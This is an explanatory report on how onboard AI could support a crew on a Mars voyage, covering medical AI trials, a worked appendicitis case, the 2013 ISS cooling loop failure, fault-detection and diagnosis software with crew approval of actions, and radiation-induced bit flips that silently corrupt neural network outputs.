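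Robert Korom and colleagues (2025), from OpenAI and the clinic chain Penda Health, followed 39,849 visits to 15 clinics in Nairobi. Their trial is the closest to conditions on a spacecraft in one respect, because many of the staff were clinical officers, who have less training than physicians. Some staff had software that checked their notes in the background and flagged likely mistakes, though they could ignore its warnings. Independent doctors judged that staff with the software made 16 per cent fewer diagnostic errors and 13 per cent fewer treatment errors than those without it. Patients in the two groups reported similar recoveries, perhaps because most of them had minor illnesses.

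People with no medical training may gain nothing from consulting a language model about a medical problem. Andrew Bean and colleagues (2026) gave 1,298 members of the British public descriptions of medical problems and asked them what was wrong and where to seek help. When the language models received the full description, they identified a relevant condition in 95 per cent of cases. People who talked to the same models identified one in less than 35 per cent of cases, no better than people without the models. Participants left out important details or failed to pick the right suggestion from the answer.

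The difference between Nairobi and Britain matters for choosing a crew. A medical officer with a few months' training probably falls between the clinical officers and the public. If everyone in a crew of four is equally likely to fall ill, there is a one-in-four chance that the patient is the medical officer, which would leave a pilot or a geologist to question the software. Practice before launch could narrow the gap, and so could software that asks the questions itself and takes readings directly from the instruments.

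AI can also guide beginners through an ultrasound scan. Cristiana Baloescu and colleagues (2025) had health workers without ultrasound expertise scan the lungs of 176 patients while software told them how to move the probe. More than 98 per cent of the scans were good enough for a diagnosis, about the same share as for experts. Similar help would be valuable in orbit, but the software was trained on patients lying in bed under gravity. In weightlessness, organs shift and loose fluid does not collect where beginners learn to look for it. Data on sick people in space are so scarce that nobody can yet say how much worse medical AI would perform there.

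### Suspected appendicitis on the way to Mars

Appendicitis is a good test of these findings because it is common on Earth, hard to confirm and sometimes fatal if untreated. About one person in a thousand gets it each year, so a crew of four would have roughly a 1 per cent chance of a case over three years.

Suppose an astronaut 20 light-minutes from Earth wakes with pain around the navel. Over several hours the pain moves to the lower right of the abdomen, and the patient loses all appetite, feels nauseated and develops a slight fever. The table gives the time available at each step and the level of delegation the trials support.

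| Step | Time available | Can Earth answer? | Level of delegation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice the illness | Hours | Yes | The machine advises by raising an alert |
| Question, examine and scan the patient | Hours | Yes | The machine advises and guides the probe |
| Settle on a likely diagnosis | About a day | Yes, except in a blackout | The machine advises, and doctors on Earth check |
| Start antibiotics | Hours, if the patient is stable | Usually | The machine advises, and the crew decides |
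| Treat septic shock | About an hour | Not in time | The machine advises, and a drug pump acts after approval |
| Drain an abscess or operate | Hours to days | For planning only | The machine advises |

Appendicitis usually leaves enough time to consult a surgeon on Earth. Nina Bickell and colleagues (2006) found that the appendix had burst in at most 2 per cent of patients treated within 36 hours of their first symptoms. The risk was about 5 per cent in each 12-hour period after that. If each exchange with Earth takes 55 minutes, 36 hours allows 39 rounds of questions and answers. A surgeon in Houston could look at the ultrasound images, ask for a better one and still reply in time.

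The diagnosis would be uncertain. Doctors often use the Alvarado score, which gives up to ten points for symptoms, signs and blood results. They treat seven or more as probable appendicitis. Three of the ten points depend on white blood cells. Without a blood count, a patient with every symptom and sign scores seven, and one with all but a fever scores six. A small blood analyser might therefore help this patient more than a better language model.

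How sure the crew must be depends on what it plans to do. If an unnecessary treatment does harm H and a necessary one does good B, the treatment is worthwhile when the probability of the disease exceeds

p* = H / (H + B).

Suppose, using invented figures, that the crew puts the chance of appendicitis at 60 per cent, and that a beginner's scan detects 70 per cent of cases and correctly clears 80 per cent of people without it. A positive scan raises the chance to 84 per cent and a negative one lowers it to 36 per cent. If antibiotics do 20 times as much good to a patient who needs them as harm to one who does not, they are worth giving when the chance of appendicitis is above about 5 per cent, so the crew should give them whatever the scan shows. If a needless operation in weightlessness would do nine times as much harm as a necessary one would do good, the chance must be above 90 per cent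 to justify operating, and even a positive scan is not enough. An AI that is only fairly good at diagnosis could therefore be reliable enough to guide the use of antibiotics but not surgery.

Antibiotics would be the sensible first treatment in any case. In CODA, an American trial of 1,552 adults with appendicitis, 71 per cent of those who received antibiotics avoided surgery for at least 90 days. About half needed or chose an operation within three to four years, roughly the length of a Mars mission. Some of them would have waited longer if no surgeon had been available, so the share who could not have avoided surgery is probably lower.

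If the infection spreads, the patient may develop septic shock, in which blood pressure falls and organs begin to fail. International guidelines call for antibiotics within an hour. A reply from Earth takes 55 minutes and preparing an injection takes another ten, so a crew that waited for the reply would miss that limit. The crew still wouldn't need to leave the decision to an AI, because doctors on Earth would have been following the patient since the first symptoms and could send conditional orders in advance, such as which drug to give, and at what dose, if blood pressure drops below a set value. The AI would recognise the condition and show the crew the right order.

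The argument for giving the assistant more authority is strongest during solar conjunction, or when an illness runs its course in an hour. The assistant is then the crew's only source of advice, and the trials suggest the crew should usually follow it. The trials give much less support for letting the assistant overrule a conscious medical officer, since nobody has tested an AI that treats emergency patients on its own. People also tend to follow a machine's advice too readily, so the medical officer should write down a diagnosis before looking at the assistant's.

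### Drug doses

Machines already give some drugs without a person approving each dose. Many people with type 1 diabetes wear a glucose sensor and a pump that adjusts their insulin every few minutes. In a six-month trial of 168 patients, Sue Brown and colleagues (2019) found that the automatic system raised the share of time patients spent at safe glucose levels from 61 to 71 per cent, while the share stayed at 59 per cent in the comparison group. The sensor measures what the drug changes, the controller has fixed limits, and the patient can switch it off. Under those conditions, it is reasonable to let a machine act unless someone vetoes it, and a crew could use the same design to control oxygen or a sedative once engineers had tested it.

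A language model choosing an antibiotic dose has none of these advantages, because the effect appears only after a day or two. The model may also calculate correctly from a source that is wrong. A separate program with fixed rules should check every dose against the patient's weight, allergies and other medicines, and reject any amount above a set maximum.

Aging drugs and a limited supply make dosing harder than on Earth. Thomas Diaz and colleagues (2024) found shelf lives for 91 of the drugs stocked on the ISS, and 54 of them would expire within 36 months. An expired drug may still work, but the crew would not know how well. Each course of treatment also leaves less for the next patient.

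Serena Auñón-Chancellor and colleagues (2020) describe an astronaut on the ISS who had a blood clot in a neck vein, found during an ultrasound scan for research. The station had a limited supply of an injectable blood thinner. After 33 days, doctors lowered the daily dose to make it last until a cargo ship brought tablets, which the patient started on day 42. A Mars crew would have no resupply, and the choice between a full dose now and a lower dose for longer would depend on a forecast of the patient's whole illness. An AI could calculate the options well, but there are almost no similar patients from whom it, or anyone else, could have learned which is best.

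### Operations and other invasive procedures

No one has operated on a human in space. Blood can form floating drops, the patient and the surgeon both need to be strapped down, and a small crew can donate little blood for a transfusion. A trained medical officer can give an injection or insert a urinary catheter, and with practice might be able to drain an abscess with a needle under ultrasound. Opening the abdomen is much harder, because knowing the procedure is only a small part of being able to perform it.

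Surgical robots are improving, but autonomous surgery is still at an early stage. Ji Woong Kim and colleagues (2025) at Johns Hopkins University trained a robot on videos of surgeons. It then clipped and cut the vessels of eight pig gallbladders without human help, succeeding every time and correcting several of its own errors. The organs were outside the body, so they did not bleed or move with breathing, and no patient was at risk if the robot failed. In 2024, surgeons in Nebraska remotely controlled a small robot on the ISS to cut rubber bands, with a delay of under a second. Remote control would not work for a crew 20 light-minutes away.

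For the foreseeable future, AI can show a crew where to cut but cannot be trusted to operate. The nearest precedent for surgery in such isolation relied on a trained surgeon. In 1961 Leonid Rogozov, the only doctor at a Soviet Antarctic station, removed his own appendix under local anaesthetic while a driver and a meteorologist handed him instruments and held a mirror. Australia now requires doctors who spend the winter alone at its Antarctic stations to have their appendix out beforehand, and a space agency could ask the same of a Mars crew. The agency would have to weigh a small surgical risk to four healthy people against a 1 per cent chance that one of them needs the operation where no one can perform it.

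## Whether onboard AI can handle a spacecraft failure nobody foresaw

Engineers know far more about a spacecraft than doctors know about a patient. They have its drawings, they chose where to put its sensors, and they can break a copy of it on the ground to see what happens. An AI should therefore find a broken pump easier to diagnose than an illness. But engineers remove or prepare for the faults they can think of, so many of the dangerous faults that remain are ones they didn't foresee.

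### The failure of Cooling Loop A

On 11 December 2013, software on the ISS shut down the pump in Cooling Loop A because the loop had become too cold to run safely. Loop A is one of two external loops that use liquid ammonia to carry the station's heat to radiators. *Determining Simulation Fidelity Necessary for Evaluating Onboard Vehicle Capabilities and Crew Roles* (Wu, Parisi and colleagues, 2024) reports six alarms in the first minute, four of which sounded aboard, and more than 30 over the next half hour. Loop B could not take over all the cooling, so roughly half of the station's equipment was at risk of overheating.

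Running the pump was dangerous too. In the station's heat exchangers, the ammonia takes heat from water that circulates through the cabin. If the ammonia is too cold, the water can freeze, expand and break the wall between the two fluids, which would let toxic ammonia into the air.

At first, Mission Control told the crew to carry on with their normal work while the controller responsible for cooling began restarting the pump. Other controllers worked out which equipment to switch off and which to move to Loop B. After half an hour, controllers realised the faulty loop was still too cold. They had commanded its flow control valve to send all the ammonia around the radiators instead of through them, but the valve had jammed. They spent the next few hours commanding it to different positions to see how the loop responded, while engineers searched the valve's manufacturing records, which existed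 only on the ground. The crew helped switch off equipment at the end of their day.

Over the following week, the ground team tried heaters, other valves and turning the pump's power off and on, but nothing restored normal cooling. Parisi and colleagues report that the work went on around the clock for 12 days, in four shifts. Rick Mastracchio and Mike Hopkins replaced the pump module in two spacewalks, on 21 and 24 December. Until then, a failure in Loop B would have left the station with no cooling.

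### The same failure on the way to Mars

Parisi and colleagues replayed the first two hours on paper with a signal delay of 20 minutes each way. Two of the four astronauts restart the pump, one carrying out the procedure and the other checking it, as controllers do in Houston, while the other two decide what to switch off. When the loop stays cold, the astronauts have to test the valve themselves, because controllers would not risk sending commands to a ship whose current state they cannot see. Someone on the crew also has to keep Earth informed.

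Earth's first advice would be out of date when it arrived. On Buckland and colleagues' timeline, it reaches the ship 55 minutes after the first alarm. Houston sends it at minute 35, when its newest data is from minute 15. In 2013 it took half an hour to discover that the restart had not solved the problem, so Houston would probably send its advice believing that it had.

A crew that also assumed the valve had obeyed its command could lose the ship. Parisi and colleagues warn that the astronauts might think the loop was safe while it was circulating fluid cold enough to freeze a heat exchanger. In the NASA replay, which describes its own timeline as optimistic, the crew finds the jammed valve in time.

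The table compares the work done in 2013 with what a machine aboard could do using current methods.

| Step | Who did it in 2013 | Role for a machine on a Mars ship |
|---|---|---|
| Stop the pump | Station software | Could do |
| Sort more than 30 alarms | Flight controllers | Could do, where engineers have mapped how the systems affect one another |
| Restart the pump | Flight controllers, with a written procedure | Could do, after approval |
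| Choose what to switch off or move to Loop B | Controllers for each system | Could suggest, from priorities set before launch |
| Detect that the loop is still too cold | Flight controllers | Could do |
| Trace the problem to the valve | Controllers and engineers | Could suggest causes and tests |
| Find another way to run the loop | Controllers and engineers | Could suggest, but people would have to check it |
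| Replace the pump module | Two astronauts | Could not do |

After the first few hours, engineers on Earth could again do much of the thinking. Twelve days leave time for more than 300 exchanges of 55 minutes each, so engineers could look for workarounds for a Mars crew, as they did for a week in 2013. The exception is solar conjunction, when the blackouts of 13 to 21 days that McBrayer and colleagues predict could last for the whole repair.

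### Why prepared responses run out

The station's software stopped the pump as designed, and the controllers had a procedure for restarting it. But they had none for a restart that appeared to work while the valve did not respond to commands. This is what Vera means by calling today's procedures "one failure deep".

Writing more procedures would help only up to a point. A ship with procedures for 500 single faults would need nearly 125,000 more to cover every pair. The two faults in most pairs would be unrelated, but the right response can also depend on which fault came first and what the crew was doing at the time.

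A second fault can also appear during the repair of the first. On 5 July 2010, the station's American oxygen generator shut down after a fault in the stack of cells that splits water into oxygen and hydrogen, and the station had to rely on the Russian generator. Engineers feared that damaged membranes could let hydrogen leak into the oxygen and cause a fire or explosion, so two days later they decided to replace the unit. First they had to flush its water loop, as Wu and colleagues describe. During the flush, a power switch tripped and the generator shut down again, and several attempts to restart it failed.

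The cause was a "math fault". The flush had produced unusual sensor readings, and a calculation in the generator's software had failed on them. Specialists judged that this was unlikely to happen again, repeated the flush the next day and then replaced the unit. Software could probably have found the error message faster than the specialists, but deciding that it was safe to continue required understanding why the readings were strange.

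In her presentation *When Earth Is A Pale Blue Dot*, Wu says unforeseen failures are hard to handle because they affect a critical system, nobody understands the cause at first, information is poor and time is short. She calls adaptive software that can solve unanticipated problems a "long pole" challenge, engineers' slang for the task most likely to delay a whole project.

### Detecting the fault

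Detection is the stage for which the evidence is strongest. One method uses a physics-based model to predict what each sensor should read, given the commands the ship has received. For one sensor, the difference between the reading y and the prediction ŷ is divided by the spread s that normal noise would produce:

z = (y − ŷ) / s.

Suppose, with invented figures, that a model of Loop A predicts 3 °C a few minutes after the valve goes to full bypass, with a standard deviation of 2 °C. If the sensor reads −17 °C, the reading is 10 standard deviations below the prediction (z = −10). With normally distributed noise, a z beyond ±4 would occur by chance about once in 16,000 readings, so something is clearly wrong. A Kalman filter extends this comparison to many sensors and updates both its prediction and its estimate of the uncertainty after each reading.

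The method needs an accurate model of the ship and enough sensors. It misses faults that no sensor can register. Like the abort thresholds that Hanson and colleagues tested, its uncertainty estimates are only as accurate as the assumptions about noise behind them.

A learned detector uses recordings of normal operation instead of equations. It trains until it can reconstruct those recordings from a compressed version. If it then reconstructs new data badly, the data differ from what it has seen. *Automating the Deep Space Network Data Systems* (2025) describes a project that tried this with three kinds of neural network on NASA's ground antennas. Training on normal data is attractive because training data that include spacecraft faults are not available, as *Design of an Unsupervised Machine Learning Approach to Fault Detection* notes.

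A learned anomaly detector flags anything unusual, including a harmless change in the crew's routine. If it keeps learning during the flight, it may also come to treat a slow decline as normal. It usually outputs a score for how unusual the data is. Converting that score into a probability of failure requires examples of real failures, and a new ship has few.

Several groups have combined model-based and data-driven fault detection. *A Hybrid Model-Based and Data-Driven Framework for Automated Spacecraft Fault Detection* (Pesola, Kolcio and colleagues, 2023) describes a system model that calculates the differences between expected and actual behaviour, which are then passed to a data-driven stage. The team checked the method in hardware tests with deliberate faults. NASA has tried something similar on spacecraft power systems. Carbone, Csank and Tomko report that people now diagnose faults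 in these systems by studying telemetry, and warn that circuit breakers may miss some faults without constant monitoring from the ground.

NASA's power-system detector compares readings with a physics model, groups the differences into patterns, and estimates the chance that each pattern is a fault. It reached 97.4 per cent accuracy on the kinds of fault it had trained on, compared with 92.1 per cent for the physics model and a threshold alone. It also detected 92.3 per cent of cases of one fault absent from its training. These figures come from agent-techport's *MCO Earth Independent Operations (EIO) Domain* (2026), a machine-written summary of NASA project records, so they need checking against the original paper. Engineers had also thought of the unfamiliar fault and chosen it for the test. If the figures are right, they are encouraging for electrical faults of that kind, but they provide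 little evidence about other failures, such as a jammed ammonia valve.

Detection rates also leave out false alarms, which matter more on a long voyage. A detector that checks the ship every minute for three years makes about 1.6 million checks. If one check in every 10,000 gave a false alarm, the crew would get about 158 false alarms, compared with roughly five real emergencies if those occurred at the same rate as on the ISS.

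Machines can detect faults without approval as long as an unusual reading alone does not trigger anything drastic, because false alarms are then tolerable. Simple limits on temperature and pressure should also stay in place, since they are easy to check and would have caught the cold loop in 2013.

### Finding the cause

If the temperature reading is still low after a command to warm the loop, the valve may have jammed, the sensor may be wrong, or the command may never have reached the valve. A physics-based model can help diagnose the fault by simulating each possibility and comparing the results with the readings.

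Rule-based software uses links between symptoms, causes and remedies that experts have written down. It is fast and can show which rule it applied, but it cannot identify a cause that nobody entered, and a plain rule cannot represent uncertainty. A more flexible version uses a description of how each part should behave and searches for the combination of failures that best explains the readings. NASA tried this on its Deep Space 1 probe in May 1999, using software called Remote Agent, which diagnosed and recovered from several simulated faults. Partway through the trial, the software stalled because of a timing error in its own code that tests had not revealed.

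Another ammonia alarm shows why the ranking of causes matters. On 14 January 2015, an alarm on the station indicated that ammonia might be leaking into the cabin through a heat exchanger, a danger controllers had also feared in 2013. Software stopped the ventilation, and the crew shut themselves in the Russian segment. The expected signs of a leak were missing, and controllers traced the alarm to a computer that relays sensor data. Restarting the computer cleared the alarm, and tests found no ammonia.

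Lopez-Francos, Shalal and Gallagher (2026), in *Toward Evidence-Driven Human-Agent-Robot Teaming for Earth-Independent Anomaly Triage*, built a prototype that handles a version of this alarm without Earth. It worked through the problem in this order:

1. When the alarm came, a diagnostic program ranked three causes: a real leak, a faulty instrument and a harmless disturbance in the cooling system.
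2. A language model, speaking through a small desktop robot, alerted the crew and asked whether anyone had noticed irritation, haze or droplets. The diagnostic program updated its ranking with the answers.
3. Because the answers could not rule out a leak, a wheeled robot drove to a mock equipment rack, took a picture and returned an ammonia reading.
4. The diagnostic program moved the faulty instrument to the top of its list, and the language model explained why.
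5. After the crew approved, another program reset the mock instrument. The module stayed closed until a separate measurement of the air and a decision by the crew.

The system sensibly limits the language model to communicating, requesting evidence and coordinating the other programs. The model cannot rank the causes, reset equipment or declare the problem solved. The system also records negative measurements separately from failed ones, so a broken sensor cannot be taken as evidence that the air is clean.

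Suppose, again with invented figures, that the chance of a real leak is 30 per cent after the alarm. The robot detects no ammonia at one spot, which would happen 10 per cent of the time if there were a leak and 99 per cent of the time if there were none. The chance of a leak falls to

(0.3 × 0.1) / (0.3 × 0.1 + 0.7 × 0.99),

or about 4 per cent. A faulty instrument is now by far the likelier cause, but a 1-in-24 chance of ammonia is still much too high for anyone to open the hatch without a mask.

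This kind of calculation has a serious weakness with unforeseen faults because it divides all the probability among the listed causes. If the real cause is missing, a wrong one can look almost certain. Designers can reserve some probability for "something else", but they have to guess how much. Astronauts can add causes that no one listed, and Vera wants future systems to use both the crew's observations and their hypotheses.

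Lopez-Francos and colleagues report one complete run of the prototype, on a problem whose answer they knew, with synthetic telemetry and a simulated ammonia reading. They say it demonstrates only that the parts work together. It is not evidence that the method improves diagnosis. For now, a machine may reasonably rank causes and propose tests, while the crew decides when the evidence is good enough.

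### Daphne-AT in the laboratory and the habitat

Researchers led by Daniel Selva at Texas A&M University have tested Daphne-AT, a diagnostic assistant, with people. It monitors life-support readings, suggests what may have caused an anomaly and finds a procedure for it. According to *Virtual Assistant for Anomaly Resolution in Long Duration Exploration Missions* (Selva, Josan and colleagues, 2022), it draws on several hundred linked facts about components, their anomalies and the procedures that resolve them.

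Josan, Dutta and colleagues (2022), in *Results from First Laboratory Testing of Virtual Assistant Daphne-AT*, gave 12 people with scientific or technical backgrounds five life-support problems to solve with the assistant and five without it. Daphne-AT raised the average number of problems they correctly identified, diagnosed and resolved from 2.7 to 4.1, though they still failed on nearly one in five. It also lowered their average score on a standard workload scale from 66 to 46.

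The advantage largely disappeared in a more realistic setting. Eight crews of four, including engineers and pilots, each spent 45 days in NASA's HERA habitat. Texas A&M Engineering reports that across all the crews, the assistant made no significant difference to how quickly they resolved anomalies, although early in the campaign Selva and colleagues had reported significant improvements in all their results so far. Selva attributes part of the difference between the settings to training, since the habitat crews had more experience and practice with the problems.

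If he is right, an assistant like this may help most with problems the crew has not practised, which would make it useful on a three-year voyage, as training fades. The experiment does not establish this, because the fact network came largely from procedures already in use in the habitat. Daphne-AT helped people find a known answer under time pressure. On Loop A it could have found the restart procedure, but the trouble began where that procedure ended.

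Better tests will need simulators with more realistic software. Wu and colleagues found that most NASA facilities reproduce the physical conditions of spaceflight, such as isolation, but that their software has very limited realism. Selva told them that HERA's simulated life-support system needed substantial further development before his team could use it. Tests should also measure whether the assistant adds to a busy crew's workload, since Wu notes that automation has sometimes done so when systems behaved abnormally.

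### Writing a new procedure

Once the crew knows the cause of a failure, a language model given the ship's manuals and current state can draft a repair procedure within minutes. The draft may read well and still omit a step, rely on a valve that has failed or put safe actions in a dangerous order. The model can also output a confidence estimate, but it generates that estimate in the same way as the rest of the text. Engineers would have to compare many such estimates with real outcomes before a crew could rely on them.

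ESA already uses an assistant based on a language model to help controllers compare telemetry with past faults. An unforeseen fault would require a new procedure with several steps, and language models are worse at planning one than at looking things up. UC Davis' *AI-Enabled Decision Support for EVA Operations* reports that models tested on *EVA-Bench*, a set of more than 600 tasks based on NASA spacewalks, were strong at retrieving procedures but significantly weaker at planning several steps or dealing with contingencies. The paper gives no scores, so the size of the gap is unclear, and newer models may have narrowed it.

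The same group tries to make up for this by connecting language models to a library of approved procedures and to simulations of the astronaut, the environment and the vehicle. The simulations follow fixed equations and can reject a plan that would leave the astronaut without oxygen. The group used the system to reconstruct the Apollo 14 moonwalks, which is a reasonable first test, although the outcome of the moonwalks was already known.

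A bad procedure can pass a simulation that contains the wrong fault. If Loop A were simulated with a working valve, leaving the pump on would look safe. The software should run each draft procedure once for every cause that the evidence has not ruled out. A procedure that is safe under all of them is the best choice, but there may not be one. With Loop A, stopping the pump risked overheating and running it risked ice, so somebody had to judge which would happen first.

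NASA is still looking for this capability. In January 2026 its Mars Campaign Office asked American organisations to describe technology that could help a crew diagnose and respond to critical faults during long delays or blackouts. The request covered most of a ship's systems, from life support to propulsion. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *NASA seeks industry input on AI-driven anomaly response for Earth-independent crewed missions* (2026) lists the functions NASA wanted:

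- detecting anomalies and proposing causes, with an estimate of uncertainty;
- predicting the effects on other systems and the time-to-effect;
- writing new response procedures and checking them;
- presenting all this clearly to a crew under pressure.

NASA wanted methods that would work with limited computing power and gaps in the data. Its announcement said it was evaluating technology with simulated data, test equipment and data from the ISS, including demonstrations on power distribution, urine processors and carbon dioxide scrubbers. These systems are good choices because a crew depends on all three, but the announcement gave no results, so the demonstrations are not yet evidence that the technology works.

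The request was for planning only and offered no contract. Replies were due on 18 February, and it is unclear what NASA has done with them. According to agent-techport, the agency's anomaly-response project is due to run until 2030 and to take its technology from readiness level 3 (an early laboratory proof) to level 6 (a prototype tested in realistic conditions). The technology would still need more work before a crew could depend on it.

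Until onboard AI has a record of handling unforeseen failures, it should only draft new procedures. Engineers on Earth should check each draft whenever there is time. If there is no time, the crew should take the smallest reversible step that keeps everyone alive and leave the full repair until the engineers have replied.

### Carrying it out

Carrying out a recovery procedure is technically easier than it looks. Before the spacewalks, the ground team tried to revive Loop A only by sending commands, and an onboard computer could send the same ones. The computer would also be less likely than a tired astronaut to skip a step.

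In the design by Lopez-Francos and colleagues, a fixed program carries out commands. The crew must approve any action that changes the ship, except protective responses approved before the flight. When nobody is aboard, the software may take only reversible actions that people have authorised in advance. Actions that only gather information need less control.

Loop A shows that this last distinction is not always clear. Moving the valve was the best way to learn what was wrong with it, but each movement also changed the loop's temperature and might have brought it closer to freezing. A diagnostic program allowed to run its own tests could cause an accident while investigating a fault. Tests that move fluid, switch power or change pressure should therefore count as changes to the ship and require the crew's approval.

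For familiar procedures, such as restarting a pump, the crew could approve the whole sequence at once, with limits at which the software stops. If equipment is overheating and the crew does not respond, the software could be allowed to restart the pump by itself. It should carry out a new procedure one step at a time, with a predicted reading after each command, and stop if the actual reading differs, since the diagnosis may be wrong.

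Some work has to be done by hand, and people doing it can notice things the sensors miss. During the oxygen generator repair, the crew saw moisture after disconnecting a hose, and it took specific expertise to know that this was unusual. Replacing the pump module would be harder still. Controllers on the ground normally guide astronauts through a spacewalk in constant conversation. On a Mars ship with a crew of four, two would be outside, and the other two would have to guide them while running a ship with half its cooling.

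## How AI can fail in deep space in ways it does not on Earth

The software that advises a crew may be faulty when they are already handling another problem, such as when two astronauts are outside replacing a pump and the other two are running a ship with half its cooling. Wang notes that most branches of AI were developed with plentiful data, easy maintenance, fast communication and frequent human checks. A Mars ship would have little of these, so a failure that is a nuisance on Earth could kill its crew.

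### Stopping, replacing and learning from a fleet

A self-driving car that loses a sensor can usually pull over. An airliner can't stop in the air, but airlines plan routes for twin-engined aircraft so that an airport is always within a set flying time, often three hours. If a hospital's decision software crashes, the staff go back to paper.

On a Mars ship, switching off the AI may be the most dangerous choice. Four people breathe out about four kilograms of carbon dioxide a day. If the AI ran the equipment that removes it, and the crew shut the AI down without a substitute, the gas would reach 3 per cent of the air in a 100-cubic-metre cabin in about 30 hours, enough to cause headaches and breathlessness.

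Replacements are also easier to find on Earth. When a ventilator breaks down, a nurse can squeeze a bag by hand to keep the patient breathing while a colleague fetches another machine. Google's technicians swap failed AI chips by hand, which *Towards a future space-based, highly scalable AI infrastructure system design* (Agüera y Arcas, Beals and colleagues, 2025) calls "impracticable in space", referring to uncrewed satellites. Astronauts could swap a chip, but only if they had brought a spare.

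Operators on Earth also learn from many copies of the same machine, whereas the first Mars ship would be the only one of its kind. On 2 October 2023, a Cruise robotaxi in San Francisco hit a woman whom another car had thrown into its path. The robotaxi stopped, then tried to pull over with her underneath and dragged her about six metres. Cruise took its driverless cars off the road and recalled the software in 950 of them, so the whole fleet benefited from one car's mistake.

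Deep space is in some ways easier for AI than Earth. A robotaxi has to handle cyclists, roadworks and children, whereas a ship coasting to Mars meets no traffic, and its crew have trained with its software for years.

### How a particle changes an answer

The atmosphere and magnetic field protect computers on Earth from most cosmic rays, which are atomic nuclei travelling at close to the speed of light. In deep space these particles pass through the hull and the electronics behind it. A particle that crosses a chip leaves a trail of electric charge, which can turn a stored 0 into a 1 or the reverse. Often this bit flip has no effect because the program never uses the damaged data. The dangerous outcome is a program that finishes normally but gives a wrong output with no sign of an error, which *Characterizing a Neutron-Induced Fault Model for Deep Neural Networks* (2022) calls silent data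 corruption.

The harm to a neural network depends on which bit flips. A common format stores each of the network's weights, the numbers it learned in training, in 16 bits: one for the sign, eight for the size and seven for the digits. If a particle flips the last digit bit of a weight of 0.5, the weight becomes 0.504 and the network's behavior barely changes. If it flips the first size bit, the weight becomes about 1.7 × 10³⁸, which makes the other numbers in the calculation negligible. *Not All Errors Are Equal* (2026) describes how a single flip can spread through a language model's calculations and change its answer. Because the model generates each word from the previous ones, an early error can also affect the rest of the text.

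In *Understanding LLM Hallucinations Caused by Soft Errors* (2026), Wen, Ma and colleagues simulated this damage by flipping bits in language models with one to eight billion parameters, which worked on mathematics and programming problems. Flipping many bits made the models produce gibberish, but flipping few usually led to fluent text with faulty logic, which a crew is much less likely to notice.

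The table applies the error rates that Wen and colleagues list for different hardware to the medical model in Garcia and colleagues' design. That model has 24 billion parameters and takes up 384 billion bits.

| Hardware | Share of bits in error | Flipped bits in the medical model |
|---|---|---|
| Data-centre memory with error correction | 10⁻¹² to 10⁻¹¹ | 0.4 to 4 |
| Memory on the chip itself, at normal voltage | 10⁻¹⁰ to 10⁻⁸ | 38 to 3,840 |
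| Systems exposed to radiation | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 384,000 to 3.8 million |

The rates in the last row come from earlier studies that do not specify how long the errors had to build up, and a ship's software could repair its memory continually, so the row should not be taken as a forecast for a Mars ship. But a large model's size doesn't guarantee its safety. *Rotated Robustness* (2026) reports 500 trials with random bit flips in a small language model. Most did little harm, but 26 made the model collapse, and in some of these a single flipped bit was enough to reproduce the failure.

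### Results from particle beams and the space station

Engineers test how chips handle radiation by putting them in a particle beam, which delivers years of exposure in minutes. In *Proton Irradiation Characterization of an Open-Source ML Accelerator*, Memon, Graczyk and colleagues (2026) tested a small computer this way while it sorted photographs into ten classes. In one run it classified 61 images correctly and then labelled the next 39 "bird", although the test set contained no birds. The program kept running at its usual speed, and the system log, memory test and power readings showed nothing unusual. The errors stopped only because the computer was scheduled to reload its settings. The beam also interrupted the work seven times, and recovery ranged from restarting one program to cutting the power.

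Two episodes of wrong answers are too few to give a reliable rate. But the test does show that a watchdog can miss a complete failure of judgement if it checks only whether the software is running.

*EdgeCortix SAKURA-II Machine-Learning Accelerator SEE Heavy Ion Test Report* (Roffe, Stansberry and colleagues, 2025) describes a NASA test that fired heavy ions at a commercial AI chip. The chip lost its connection or crashed and needed a restart more often than it gave wrong answers. Some wrong predictions disappeared at the next image, while others lasted until a full reset. The chip suffered no permanent damage.

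Both tests used image networks, and *Analysis of LLM Vulnerability to GPU Soft Errors* (2026) warns that such results may not apply to language models. Google's test is more relevant because it ran a transformer, the type of network behind today's language models. In a proton beam, its chip produced about one silent error for every 17 rad (a unit of absorbed radiation dose). Agüera y Arcas and colleagues expect a shielded satellite in low orbit to receive 150 rad a year, enough for about nine such errors. At that rate, a system that monitors the ship around the clock would be exposed to about 26 errors over three years, while a medical assistant that the crew uses for an hour a day would be exposed to about one.

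The figure for Mars could be higher or lower. A detector on the way to Mars with the Curiosity rover measured a dose equivalent to about 18 rad a year, according to Cary Zeitlin and colleagues (2013). Part of that dose comes from heavy nuclei, which each deposit far more energy in a chip than a proton does, and Google tested only protons. The total dose is less worrying. Google's memory chips first showed irregularities at 2,000 rad, far more than a three-year voyage would deliver at Curiosity's rate, though a large solar storm could add to it.

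Simulations of radiation damage that flip one bit at a time may be inaccurate. *Thinking Inside the Box* reports that in beam tests equivalent to more than 1,000 years in space, faults in Google's AI chips corrupted whole rectangular blocks of a calculation's output.

Experience on the ISS is more reassuring. *Benchmarking Deep Learning Models on Myriad and Snapdragon Processors for Space Applications*, by Dunkel, Swope and colleagues, reports that neural networks run there on ordinary commercial chips gave the same output as on the ground. Data Center Dynamics reports that Hewlett Packard Enterprise, which built the station's Spaceborne Computer, recorded more single-bit errors than on Earth but caught them all. However, about half of the first machine's disks failed within a year, according to InsideHook's *The International Space Station Has A Working Supercomputer*. The station also flies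 inside Earth's magnetic field and avoids the polar regions, where radiation is stronger, so reliable computing there proves little about a Mars voyage.

### Protection and its price

Error-correcting memory typically adds eight check bits to every 64 bits of data, which lets it repair one flipped bit in each group and detect two. For the medical model, this adds six gigabytes to the original 48, a modest increase. But it protects only stored data. In Google's test, errors in the chip's arithmetic and internal memory made some results wrong even though the error-correcting memory had detected no error.

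Two-out-of-three voting, which launch abort systems use for their sensors, also catches most arithmetic errors if three chips do the same calculation, but it takes three times the power. An Nvidia A100, the processor in Garcia and colleagues' portable computer, draws 250 to 400 watts depending on the version, so three would need up to 1.2 kilowatts, plus radiators for the heat. The chip that NASA tested is rated at 8 watts, but its 16 gigabytes of memory could hold only a third of the medical model.

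A check that takes less computation uses the fact that neural networks mostly multiply tables of numbers. If C = AB, then adding up the columns of C must give the same result as adding up the columns of A and multiplying the totals by B. If the two results differ by more than rounding error, the software repeats the calculation. NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) has a project to show that this method can protect neural networks on commercial chips with less overhead than triple voting.

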